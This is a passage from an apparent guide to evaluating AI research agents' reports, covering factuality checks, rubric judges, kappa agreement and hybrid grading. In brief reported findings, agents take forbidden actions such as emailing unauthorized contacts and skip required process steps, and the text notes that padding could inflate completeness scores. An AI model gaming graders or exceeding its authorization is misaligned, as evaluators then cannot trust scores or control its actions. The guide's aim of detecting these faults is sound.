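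Chen, Li and colleagues tried two remedies: turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and giving the revision to a separate model. Both reduced the damage to content but did not reliably protect citations. For OpenAI's agent, faithfulness after a content request fell by 22 points with no remedy, 26 with the plan and 30 with the separate model. An evaluator who asks for a revision should therefore repeat the citation and fact checks on the new version.

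### DREAM's case for a grader that can do research

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, February 2026), a paper mainly from Amazon Web Services, argues that a grader needs research abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, a principle it calls "capability parity". An agent can search the web, compare sources and take account of today's date. A model that grades from memory has no information about a law passed last week, and a grader that reads only the cited pages will miss a newer page that contradicts them. Either could give a high score to a fluent, well-cited report that is wrong.

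The argument is convincing for facts that change, but not every check needs an agent. DREAM uses an ordinary model to judge writing quality. An expert's list of key facts can also expose an outdated report without a new search, as long as someone keeps the list current. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that searching makes grading slower and more expensive, and that a search engine may return poor evidence.

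DREAM checks facts in five steps:

1. A model extracts the 30 most important factual claims. It knows the current date, so it can interpret phrases such as "the current deadline".
2. It writes neutral search queries. To check "inflation dropped to 2%", for example, it searches for "current inflation rate", which is more likely to find evidence on both sides.
3. It reads the results once for passages that support the claim and again for passages that contradict it.
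4. It labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. It calculates the score:

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

Unverifiable claims don't affect the score. The limit of 30 claims keeps costs down but leaves much of a long report unchecked. In the revision study, Chen, Li and colleagues analyzed the citations of four agents, whose first drafts averaged 62 to 153 claims, depending on the agent.

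DREAM also scores writing, reasoning, citations, the reputation of sources and coverage of key information. To score coverage, an agent researches the question and lists yes-or-no questions about what the report should contain. To score reasoning, it writes challenging questions and a plan for checking the report's answers against outside evidence.

### DREAM's controlled tests

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether graders detect outdated information, using 20 questions on fast-changing subjects such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. An open-source agent wrote three reports on each question. One used information available in December 2025, another used only information from before January 2025, and the third used only information from before January 2024. The table compares DREAM's coverage score with two scores from RACE, the part of DeepResearch Bench that grades writing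 and analysis.

| Average score | Current information | Nothing after January 2025 | Nothing after January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| DREAM coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

RACE scores barely changed when a report's information was almost a year old. For the TikTok question, one RACE criterion was whether the report gave the deadline for selling the company's American business, and a report with an old deadline could satisfy it. DREAM's criterion required the current deadline, January 23, 2026. RACE even gave higher scores to the outdated reports on the pope. DREAM made similar errors on two of the 20 questions, giving higher scores to reports whose information stopped at January 2025.

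This experiment tests DREAM's coverage score, not its factuality score. The agent writes its questions from current facts, so an outdated report is almost certain to fail some of them. The result shows that the design works as intended, but not that its scores match expert readers' scores.

DREAM tested factuality with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false one, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and each claim had a source that supported it. DREAM then replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones. The score from FACT, DeepResearch Bench's citation check, stayed at about 100% throughout, as it should, because every source supported its claim. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

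Many of the false claims were well-known myths, such as a flat Earth, which a web search can easily correct. Errors about a local electricity network would be harder to catch. Some pairs were less clear-cut. One contrasts a claim that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity with a claim that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. These are different quantities, so the second claim doesn't strictly disprove the first. The test gave the claims directly to the graders, so it did not measure how well DREAM finds false claims in a full report.

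A test of reasoning used ten pairs of reports based on the same source material. One report in each pair was sound, and the other had flaws such as circular arguments and selective evidence. RACE scored the flawed reports about 9% lower on average, but it scored the flawed report higher in several pairs. DREAM's reasoning scores were about 40% lower for the flawed reports.

Human raters also compared the grading questions that DREAM's agent wrote with and without access to outside sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, access raised the average rating from 0.83 to 0.92 for coverage questions and from 0.84 to 0.93 for reasoning questions. This supports giving the grader a search tool, although the raters judged the questions rather than the resulting scores.

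In all three controlled tests, Ben Avraham and colleagues compared their own method with rival methods on material they had prepared themselves, and the samples were small. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but an independent team should repeat the tests.

They also graded three open-source agents on questions from three benchmarks. In the table below, citation integrity combines the share of claims that have citations and the share of those citations that are valid.

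| Agent | Factuality | Citation integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 58.15 | 4.78 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 55.09 | 1.03 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 44.64 | 15.92 |

Of the three agents, the one with the best citation score had the lowest factuality score, so an evaluator who judged accuracy by citations would have chosen the least accurate agent.

### The two briefings, claim by claim

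For the council, a grader searches for evidence on every claim in both briefings. The energy adviser settles the local claims that the grader can't resolve by searching, so every claim is decided.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| True, and its citation supports it | 4 | 7 |
| True, with no supporting citation | 14 | 12 |
| False, but its citation supports it | 1 | 0 |
| False, with no supporting citation | 11 | 1 |
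| Factual accuracy | 18/30 = 0.60 | 19/20 = 0.95 |

In Report A, the false claim with a supporting citation is the outdated number of new homes. Report B is far more accurate than its citation recall of 0.35 suggests, but the council would have to take 12 of its true claims on trust. The officer could ask the agent to add the missing sources, and would then need to check the revised briefing.

The score gives every false claim the same weight. Report B's single error would hardly matter if it were the year of an old consultation, but it could mislead the council if it were the total cost of the policy. The evaluator should therefore count the false claims and also read them to judge how serious each one is.

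## Judging the argument with a model or a human reader

A briefing can contain only true, well-cited claims and still give the council bad advice. Suppose Report A ends like this:

> A heat pump cuts emissions from heating by 70%. Installations in the next district doubled in the year after a similar rule took effect. A national grant is available until March. The council should therefore require heat pumps in all new homes from September.

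The first three sentences are true, and each cites a source that supports it, but the recommendation doesn't follow from them. The grant will have ended months before the rule starts, so it can't help people who buy homes built under the rule. The grant may also explain why installations doubled in the next district. The passage also leaves out the strongest evidence against the rule, which is the finding the council most needs. Builders complete 350 new homes a year in the area, and the local network can supply only 300 more heat pumps, so the rule would use up the spare capacity in about ten months.

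This passage would pass a fact check, because fact checks skip advice and the other three sentences are true. To catch the problem, a judge has to assess the argument by checking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the report weighs the evidence against that conclusion, and whether the report identifies the most important finding.

### One score, separate criteria or a comparison

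The quickest method is to ask the judge for one overall score. But the evaluator can't tell from a 7 out of 10 what is wrong with the report, and the scores tend to bunch together. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that models scoring research reports one at a time most often gave 80 or 85 out of 100, so reports of clearly different quality tied or came out in the wrong order.

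An evaluator can instead list criteria, such as "weighs the evidence against its recommendation", and ask for a verdict on each. The verdicts show where a report lost marks, and a person can check any of them. But someone has to write the criteria and decide how much each one counts.

The judge can also read two reports together and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues found that judging reports together was more accurate than scoring them separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs and 28.4 points for groups of four. However, a comparison only shows whether Report B is better than Report A, and the council also needs to know whether Report B is fit to use.

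A model's verdict can also depend on the order of the reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had models compare pairs of medical reviews in both orders. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs, and Kimi K2.6 on 23.3%. An evaluator should run each comparison in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie.

### RACE and the reference report

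RACE, the part of DeepResearch Bench that grades writing and analysis, combines criteria with a comparison. Du and colleagues designed it because their early tests gave nearly every report a high score when the judge read it alone. It has four steps:

1. For each task, a model decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the grader averages the results.
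2. The model writes specific criteria for each of the four, with a weight for each criterion.
3. It reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
4. The grader uses the weights to combine the scores into one total for each report.

The final score is:

RACE score = report's total ÷ (report's total + reference report's total)

A report as good as the reference scores 0.50. If the report's total is 6 and the reference's is 8, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. A perfect total of 10 would score only 10/18, or 0.56, against the same reference.

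The formula compresses large differences into a narrow range. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 48.9 in 2025 and Grok Deeper Search scored 40.2. Those scores correspond to totals that were about 96% of the reference reports' totals for Gemini and about 67% for Grok.

Gemini's research agent also produced the reference reports, and a Gemini model was the judge. This setup may have favored Gemini's style, so the agent's narrow lead over OpenAI Deep Research, which scored 47.0, is weak evidence that it was better.

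To test RACE, Du and colleagues had three experts score four agents' reports on each of 50 Chinese tasks. They then checked how often each method ranked a pair of reports in the same order as the experts did.

| Method | Agreement with experts on pairs |
|---|---|
| Plain request for scores | 58.9% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.1% |
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
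| One expert compared with another | 68.4% |

The reference report added almost five points, while the weights made hardly any difference. An evaluator with little time could weight every criterion equally and focus on finding a good reference report. The experts disagreed on almost a third of pairs, which limits how well any grader can match them. RACE's figure was slightly higher than the experts', but that doesn't mean it grades better than an expert.

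### ResearchRubrics and its expert-written criteria

RACE uses a model to write its criteria, while *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria written by people. The benchmark has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, a second worked with the first to improve them, and a third made the final changes. This took more than 2,800 hours, over an hour per criterion. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and were skilled at designing tests. They chose subjects they were familiar with but were not necessarily specialists, so they may have missed things a specialist would look for.

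Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of +5 marks something that a report can't do without, and −5 marks an error bad enough to make the report harmful or invalid. The judge gives each criterion a mark of 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if the report partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

score = sum of (weight × mark) for all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a report that meets one loses points. For example, a report that earns 15 of 20 positive points and has a fault worth −4 scores 11/20, or 0.55.

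Three agents took the test in 2025. Dropping the half marks lowered all their scores but did not change their order.

| Agent | With half marks | Without half marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

About half of the failures involved either combining information from several sources or meeting implicit requirements, meaning those a well-informed reader would expect to be met without asking. The grant that ends before the rule starts is a failure of this kind. But implicit requirements are among the most common criteria in the benchmark, so they would account for many of the failures even if agents found them no harder than the rest.

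Sharma and colleagues compared the model judges' verdicts with those of nine human experts using macro F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 without half marks and between 0.53 and 0.57 with them. Some of this drop is unavoidable because three possible verdicts are harder to match than two.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by up to 0.036, while having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement on Gemini's reports from 0.76 to 0.56. It is therefore better to use short criteria with examples, such as "identifies a practical limit on the policy (e.g., network capacity, trained installers)".

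### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) tested whether more elaborate methods bring a model's scores closer to an expert's.

| Method | How the model grades |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | Reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one step |
| Metaprompting | Uses a more detailed rubric that a model has rewritten |
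| List of items | Marks each item separately as yes or no, and code adds up the marks |
| Criteria decomposition | Uses weighted criteria that a model has derived from the rubric |
| Prompt optimization | Uses instructions that software has tuned on artificial examples |

The researchers tested the methods on four sets of expert-graded work: argumentative essays by school pupils, answers to biology questions, records of agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The single rubric usually came closest to the experts' scores. Criteria decomposition had a larger error than the best method in every test. Prompt optimization also did poorly, possibly because it fitted its artificial examples too closely.

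Of the four, the essays are the closest to research reports. Three administrative assistants with no special training in writing graded 47 essays each, and their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 16% of the scale. With the single rubric, GPT-4.1's average error was three percentage points lower. Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with the model took less than a thousandth as much time and money.

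This result doesn't necessarily count against detailed criteria like those in ResearchRubrics, which people wrote for each request. RAND had a model break up a general rubric instead. In both studies, grading got worse when a model elaborated on what people had written.

RAND's study included no research reports and used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Still, a single rubric is a sensible starting point because it costs little to run. An evaluator can then try a more complicated method and keep it only if its scores are closer to those of human readers.

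### RubricAtlas and the missing half of an expert's report

A report can include every analysis the reader needs and still get some of them wrong. The benchmark *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore scores completeness (whether the required analysis is present) separately from argument validity (whether the reasoning is sound).

A model picked out the questions that analysts repeatedly ask about the same kind of subject in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. It turned them into 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints, grouped under 921 questions about 99 types of research. For an oil and gas producer, one question is what gives the company an advantage over similar companies and whether that advantage can last. The checkpoints include whether the report names those companies and whether it compares them using the same measures. A report that compares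 the producer with an industry average instead scores zero for that part.

This method draws on many expert reports because a typical one addressed only 54% of the questions for its type of research. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%.

The choice of report can also change which agent ranks first. Wang and colleagues repeatedly chose one expert report at random for each type of research and graded agents only on the questions it addressed. The top agent changed in 24% of these trials. When they kept the same number of questions but chose them at random, it changed in 7%. An evaluator who takes all the criteria from one excellent briefing might therefore pick a different agent than if they had used another. The council's energy adviser could read several briefings that other councils have used and note the questions that keep coming up.

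Two model judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, graded 989 reports by ten agents. They ranked the agents for completeness in almost the same order (Kendall's τ of 0.87), and both put Claude Opus 5.5 first. But GPT's scores were eight points lower on average. Claude received 59.5 out of 100 from DeepSeek and 50.6 from GPT. If the pass mark were 55, seven of the ten agents would pass with DeepSeek as the judge and none would pass with GPT.

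### Kappa, and why the judges disagreed about flaws

The two judges gave the same verdict on 85.4% of the completeness checkpoints. This sounds high, but judges who guessed would also agree on about half. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Calculating it requires a count of each combination of verdicts.

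| | GPT: met | GPT: not met |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: met | 36,457 | 8,814 |
| DeepSeek: not met | 3,049 | 33,149 |

1. The judges agreed on 36,457 + 33,149 = 69,606 of the 81,469 checkpoints, so observed agreement is 0.854.
2. DeepSeek marked 55.6% of the checkpoints as met, and GPT marked 48.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark a checkpoint as met 26.9% of the time and as not met 22.9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.498.
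3. Kappa is (0.854 − 0.498) ÷ (1 − 0.498), or 0.71.

The judges agreed much less about flaws in the arguments. Wang and colleagues gave them ten general rules and asked which ones each report broke in its passages about each question. The median kappa was 0.16. The table shows six of the rules, applied to 9,196 report-question pairs.

| Flaw | DeepSeek found | GPT found | Both found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
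| Reader can't check a key calculation | 3,030 | 1,194 | 898 | 0.29 |
| Overstated cause or contribution | 1,516 | 1,362 | 567 | 0.28 |
| Conclusion too broad or too certain | 1,138 | 711 | 271 | 0.22 |
| Missing step in the reasoning | 851 | 638 | 125 | 0.10 |
| Poor handling of conflicting evidence or uncertainty | 706 | 193 | 41 | 0.06 |
| Source not suited to the claim | 341 | 25 | 8 | 0.04 |

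The last row shows why raw agreement can mislead. The judges gave the same verdict in 96% of cases, almost entirely because both usually found nothing wrong. The agreement expected by chance was also about 96%, so kappa is close to zero.

Agreement was especially poor on missing steps and conflicting evidence, which are central to an argument's quality. A list of flaws from one model judge is therefore not a sound basis for a score, though it may still help a person, who can check each flaw against the text.

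One likely reason for the gap between 0.71 and 0.16 is that the checkpoints are specific, while a rule against "overstated" causes leaves the judge to decide what counts as overstated. The judges' different reasoning settings may also contribute, as may the fact that flaws are rarer than met checkpoints. Wang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

If vague rules are the main problem, more specific questions should help. The evaluator could ask whether the briefing compares the network's spare capacity with the number of new homes, instead of asking whether its reasoning has gaps. Wang and colleagues suggest question-specific checks like this but say the checks would need testing.

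Agreement between two models also doesn't show that either is right. The first author, a finance graduate student, marked 300 of the checkpoints without seeing the models' verdicts. Kappa between the student's marks and the models' verdicts was 0.49 for DeepSeek and 0.43 for GPT. The sample deliberately included many checkpoints on which the models had disagreed, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for a random sample. But they come from only one reader, who also helped design the benchmark.

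Completeness may not explain why a person prefers a report, either. The same author compared 20 pairs of reports and had a preference in 13. The preferred report had the higher completeness score in only eight of those 13.

### Deletion, padding and length

Wang and colleagues also changed 30 reports to see how the completeness scores responded. In one test, they deleted every passage that answered a particular question. In two others, they made each report 40% longer, once by adding text from an unrelated type of research and once by repeating the report's own paragraphs. The padding results in the table allow for the change in score when the judge graded the same report twice.

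| Change to the report | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the answer to one question (question's score, 0 to 1) | 0.64 to 0.21 | 0.57 to 0.19 |
| Add irrelevant text (report's score, 0 to 100) | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Repeat paragraphs (report's score, 0 to 100) | +0.5 | 0.0 |

The deletion test is good evidence that the score depends on the analysis. Scores fell sharply on questions whose answers were deleted and barely changed on questions that shared none of the deleted text. However, DeepSeek lowered the score on only 20 of the 27 questions and GPT on 22, so both models missed some deletions.

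No change in score from padding was distinguishable from zero. But among the agents' original reports, one 40% longer than another would score about 3.1 points higher with DeepSeek as the judge and 1.9 points higher with GPT, after allowing for differences between agents and tasks. The simplest explanation is that longer reports contained more of the required analysis. *ResearchRubrics* also found a weak correlation between length and score, and suggests the same explanation.

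But the padding test used only 30 reports, so it can't rule out effects smaller than about three points. A small reward for length could still account for much of the difference.

The padding was also easy to recognize because it was off topic. Wang and colleagues did not test empty text on the right topic. An agent padding a heat pump briefing would probably write three paragraphs on why grid capacity matters, without giving a number, rather than paste in a page about another subject. A judge might mistake those paragraphs for analysis, so the experiment doesn't show that completeness scores are safe from padding in general.

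### DeepResearch RewardBench and its judges' mistakes

Another way to reduce the influence of length is to compare reports that are about equally long. *DeepResearch RewardBench*, released by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, groups reports on the same task whose lengths, not counting web addresses, are within 10% of each other. It leaves out groups with large differences in quality because those would be too easy. The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four.

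Models first graded the reports using the rubrics from two existing benchmarks. Three people who had doctorates or were studying for one then ranked each group of reports. The rankers agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues dropped the cases the rankers could not settle.

The 19 models in the test had to pick the best report without seeing the rubric. The table shows four general language models and one reward model, which is trained to give text a numerical score.

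| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Exact order of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 62.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

GPT-4.1's 91.9% may be too high, because the model had helped score some of the reports at an early stage. It also did much worse on groups of three, which is another reason for caution. The general models usually did better than the reward models, whose training had not included research reports.

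Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong choices by three of the general models. In 63.5% of them, the judge relied on qualities outside the rubric. One pair of reports discussed whether to improve small models by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, or by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. All three judges preferred the report with more recent sources and concrete results. That report scored 6 out of 18 on the rubric and the other scored 10, because the rubric gave more weight to explaining why distillation works better.

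I am not convinced this was a mistake. A reader could reasonably prefer the report with better evidence, and the judges had no way of knowing what the rubric would reward. Judges should be given the rubric, because without it the accuracy figures partly measure how closely their priorities happen to match those of the people who wrote it.

Other errors were clearer:

- A judge called a film's real box-office figure a fabrication, because it misread a Chinese unit and made the figure ten times too large. It did not object to the same figure in the other report.
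- A judge preferred a report with no references to one with 40 real ones. It praised the first report's specific details even though it acknowledged that the citations might not be real.
- A judge chose a report for its diagrams, headings and code samples, although its main performance figures came from a single blog. The other report cited the official technical specification.

The last report was also four times as long as the one it was compared with. The paper doesn't explain why this pair was included despite the 10% limit on length.

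Benchmark labels that come partly from models may make model judges look better than they are. Chen and colleagues instead used expert judgments of outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The best combination of model and instructions averaged 67% accuracy across several kinds of writing. On DeepResearch Bench's reports, giving judges a rubric raised their average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On a new set of research reports that kept their original tables and layout, the rubric raised average accuracy only from 42% to 48%.

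One of the failures resembles Report A. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecule is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertain direction, the difficult part of the question. The model judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Using human readers

A person who knows the subject can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. For instance, someone who remembers when the grant ends would object to Report A's recommendation at once.

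Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert judgments on their new set of 640 research reports, or about $3.50 per report. The reports averaged about 10,000 tokens, so that rate is unlikely to have paid for much checking of sources.

One reader's verdict can also reflect personal taste. To get a range of views for the RACE test, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and let each judge at most three tasks.

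The council can't recruit 70 readers, but two people could mark the briefings separately and then discuss where they differ.

### The two briefings, criterion by criterion

The energy adviser writes a rubric for the council with five criteria worth four points each and one fault worth −2. A model judge scores both briefings using the formula from *ResearchRubrics*.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
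|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | +4 | Met | Met |
| The recommendation follows from the evidence | +4 | Partly met | Met |
| Identifies the network's limit as the main obstacle | +4 | Partly met | Met |
| Weighs the evidence against the recommendation | +4 | Partly met | Partly met |
| Explains who could be exempt | +4 | Met | Partly met |
| Relies on a grant that will have ended | −2 | Met | Not met |
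| Score | | 12/20 = 0.6 | 16/20 = 0.8 |

Report B recommends introducing the rule in stages, because the network can't supply a heat pump for every new home in the first year. It loses points for saying little about the cost of waiting and for not explaining who could apply for an exemption.

Report A's 0.6 looks generous for such a weak argument. The judge gave it half marks for the network's limit because the report calls grid capacity "an important consideration", though it never gives a figure for that capacity. Without half marks, A would score 0.3 and B would score 0.6. B would still rank higher, but A would no longer look like a briefing that needs only minor changes.

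## Combining rule-based checks with judgement

Report A beats Report B on length, expected terms and number of citations, but Report B does better on the judge's rubric. The evaluator has to turn these results into a verdict on each report. Combining coded checks with a judge's assessment is called hybrid grading, and which report reaches the council can depend on the rule for combining them.

### Dividing the criteria between code and a judge

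Code should check any criterion that can be written as an exact rule, because it applies the rule the same way every time. Criteria that depend on what a sentence means need a judge.

| Criterion for the council's briefing | Grader |
|---|---|
| Has about 1,500 words | Code |
| Cites at least eight different sources | Code |
| Includes the council's standard disclaimer, word for word | Code |
| States how many heat pumps the network can supply | Judge |
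| Each cited page supports its claim | Code fetches the pages, a judge compares them with the claims |
| The recommendation follows from the evidence | Judge, with a person checking the result |

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and a model judge to grade AI customer service agents in regulated industries such as banking and insurance. Code checks whether the customer confirmed a request before it was submitted, since the record shows the order of events. A model judge checks whether the agent made misleading promises, which can take many forms.

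Code can do all the grading if the output has definite correct values. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 data-processing tasks and grades the resulting tables with a separate script for each task. Each script must give full marks to a correct solution and lower marks to a version that an expert has deliberately altered. A briefing has no table of correct values, so code can grade only parts of it this way, such as the arithmetic.

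### What a judge missed when it worked alone

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capable model judge could make coded checks unnecessary by reading the rules and applying them itself. The agents being graded work with email, calendars and other services. The paper compared a hybrid grader, which uses code to detect forbidden actions such as emailing someone the task did not authorize, with a single model judge that had the full transcript and the grader's source code.

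Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the hybrid grader found. It also missed 15 of the 118 robustness problems, in which an agent failed to recover from an error such as a brief service outage. Two doctoral students reviewed the missed cases without knowing which grader had flagged them. They agreed with the hybrid grader on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases.

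Lack of evidence doesn't seem to explain the misses. When Ye and colleagues gave the judge the services' own activity logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. The judge had every relevant record but did not apply the rules reliably. In a larger comparison of 14 models, again without the logs, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

These counts include only problems that the hybrid grader found, so they exclude any it missed. The tasks also have outcomes that code can check, such as whether an email went to an unauthorized address. The results are a good reason to use code for rules about actions, but they don't show that code can grade prose. Ye and colleagues themselves use model judges for qualities such as clear writing and coherent reasoning. On 300 sampled criteria that needed a judge, the judges' scores exactly matched human scores 95% of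 the time.

### Adding weighted scores

The most common way to combine the two parts is a weighted sum:

score = w × code score + (1 − w) × judge score

Here w is the share of the score that comes from code. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for agents that operate a phone, and sets w separately for each task. If a user says "order lunch for me", code can check that the agent placed an order, and a judge can assess whether the meal suits the user. The more a task depends on the user's preferences, the more weight the judge gets.

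To test the formula, Chen and colleagues had four experts score 26 runs. The hybrid scores were closer to the experts' average than scores from rules alone. The comparison did not include a judge working alone, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for only the 35 of its 233 tasks that are graded by both code and a judge. Code alone grades 125 of the others, and a judge alone grades 73. Someone has to choose the weights for the 35 tasks, as for PinchBench's hybrid tasks.

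The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a high score on one part can make up for a failure on another. If the coded checks have a weight w of 0.6, a report that passes all of them scores at least 0.60, even if the judge gives it zero. In KnowU-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 78.9% on tasks that depended on a user's preferences but fully succeeded on only 44.2% of them. Someone who saw only the average might miss that more than half of the runs had something wrong.

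A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the ranking. If every agent gets full marks on the coded checks, those checks add 0.60 to every total and leave the order unchanged. But the totals are closer together than the judge scores, since judge scores of 0.3 and 0.9 become totals of 0.72 and 0.96.

Some evaluators limit the judge's share of the score. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates test tasks for agents, caps it at 55% so that most of every score comes from code. That cap is too high for the purpose, because it lets code's share fall to 45%, and the judge's share would have to stay below 50%.

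### Requiring every part to pass

A stricter rule is to accept work only if it passes both the coded checks and the judge, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on the other.

Yu and colleagues apply this rule to how an agent handles a customer, and separately check whether the agent achieved the right result. Of 840 runs by seven models, 582 (69.3%) achieved the right result, but only 116 (13.8%) also followed the required process. The judge and the code caught different problems. Of the 466 runs that achieved the right result without following the process, the judge alone rejected 329, the code alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99.

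One unsuitable check can make almost every run fail under this rule. In a variation of the experiment, GPT-5.4 could submit customers' requests itself instead of leaving that step to the software around it. Only one of 120 runs passed every check. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how the agent submitted requests and regraded the same conversations, 22 passed.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a grader has ten checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of good reports. If the errors are independent, only about 60% of good reports will pass all ten (0.95¹⁰).

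Strict rules don't remove the judge's errors either. Yu and colleagues compared their judge with an expert on the same 120 runs they had used to refine the judge. Their published rates imply that the judge passed 33 runs and that the expert failed ten of those.

The closest test to a council briefing comes from Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. They gave three research agents 70 management consulting tasks, some with deliberate traps in the source files, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Each task has about 15 pass/fail checks. A former consultant also scores the report from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accurate data, sound analysis, relevance, correct execution and usable format. The combined score is:

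score = 0.5 × percentage of checks passed + 0.5 × (average rubric score ÷ 3) × 100

The score falls to zero if the report gets a zero on any criterion. Under a separate rule, the report is acceptable if it has no zeros, averages at least 2.5 on the rubric and passes at least 80% of the checks.

| Agent | Combined score | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 61.4 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 52.6 | 12.9% |
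| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 38.5 | 12.9% |

o3 had 11 reports accepted and the other two agents had nine each, so the acceptance rates barely distinguish them. The combined scores differ much more, partly because Claude's reports received zeros on the rubric far more often than o3's were rejected for the same kind of failure. The combined score is therefore more useful to an evaluator choosing an agent, but a client deciding whether to use a particular report needs the acceptance rule, under which all three agents usually failed.

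### Using a gate

A gate is a check that a report must pass before any other score counts. Ye and colleagues build one into their formula:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent took any forbidden action, and even perfect work on the rest of the task can't make up for it. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Writing to one of them without asking which is right sets safety to 0. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts.

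Ye and colleagues treat minor and severe violations alike, arguing that an agent that takes a forbidden, irreversible action is not even partly fit for use. They also record the type of each violation, so other evaluators can apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents.

An evaluator might use a gate to reject reports that are empty, contain a confidential name or cite an invented source. Running the gate first saves money because the judge doesn't have to read reports that have already failed. It is still worth sending the judge a sample of the rejected reports to find out whether the gate is rejecting good ones.

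Gates do the most damage when they rely on a surface feature. Li and colleagues set the whole score to zero if an agent takes a forbidden action or its output contains a prohibited keyword. This makes sense for a password that the agent must not reveal. But if the word "guaranteed" were banned in a council briefing, the accurate sentence "Lower bills are not guaranteed" would reduce the briefing's score to zero. Under a weighted sum, the same mistake would lower the score by only a few points.

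### Sending doubtful cases to another grader

An evaluator can also let the normal grader handle most reports and send doubtful ones for a second opinion. Liu and colleagues do this with a second model. Their code looks for positive scores with weak evidence behind them, such as a run that left no output file. The second model then reads the task, the agent's actions, the output and the first judge's reasons:

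final score = 0 if the second model finds the score unsupported; otherwise the original score

The code flagged 182 of the 4,096 scores that involved a judge, and the second model changed 143 of those to zero. In 86 of those 143, the agent had repeated the same steps until it ran out of room to continue. In another 26, the first judge had mistaken the reference answer in its own rubric for the agent's answer. A report grader could make the same mistake if its rubric includes the key facts.

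Experts scored 100 runs to test the corrections. The average difference between the judge's scores and the experts' fell from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this method can't fix a problem that the code fails to flag. It also applies only to positive scores, so good work that the first judge wrongly gave zero stays at zero.

A person could replace the second model. The code flagged only 4.4% of the scores, which many teams could manage to review by hand. For reports, a large gap between the surface score and the judge's score is a sensible trigger for human review. It may mean that the report is well formatted but empty, or that the judge made a mistake. The person should also read a few unflagged reports, because a fluent report can get an undeserved high score from both graders.

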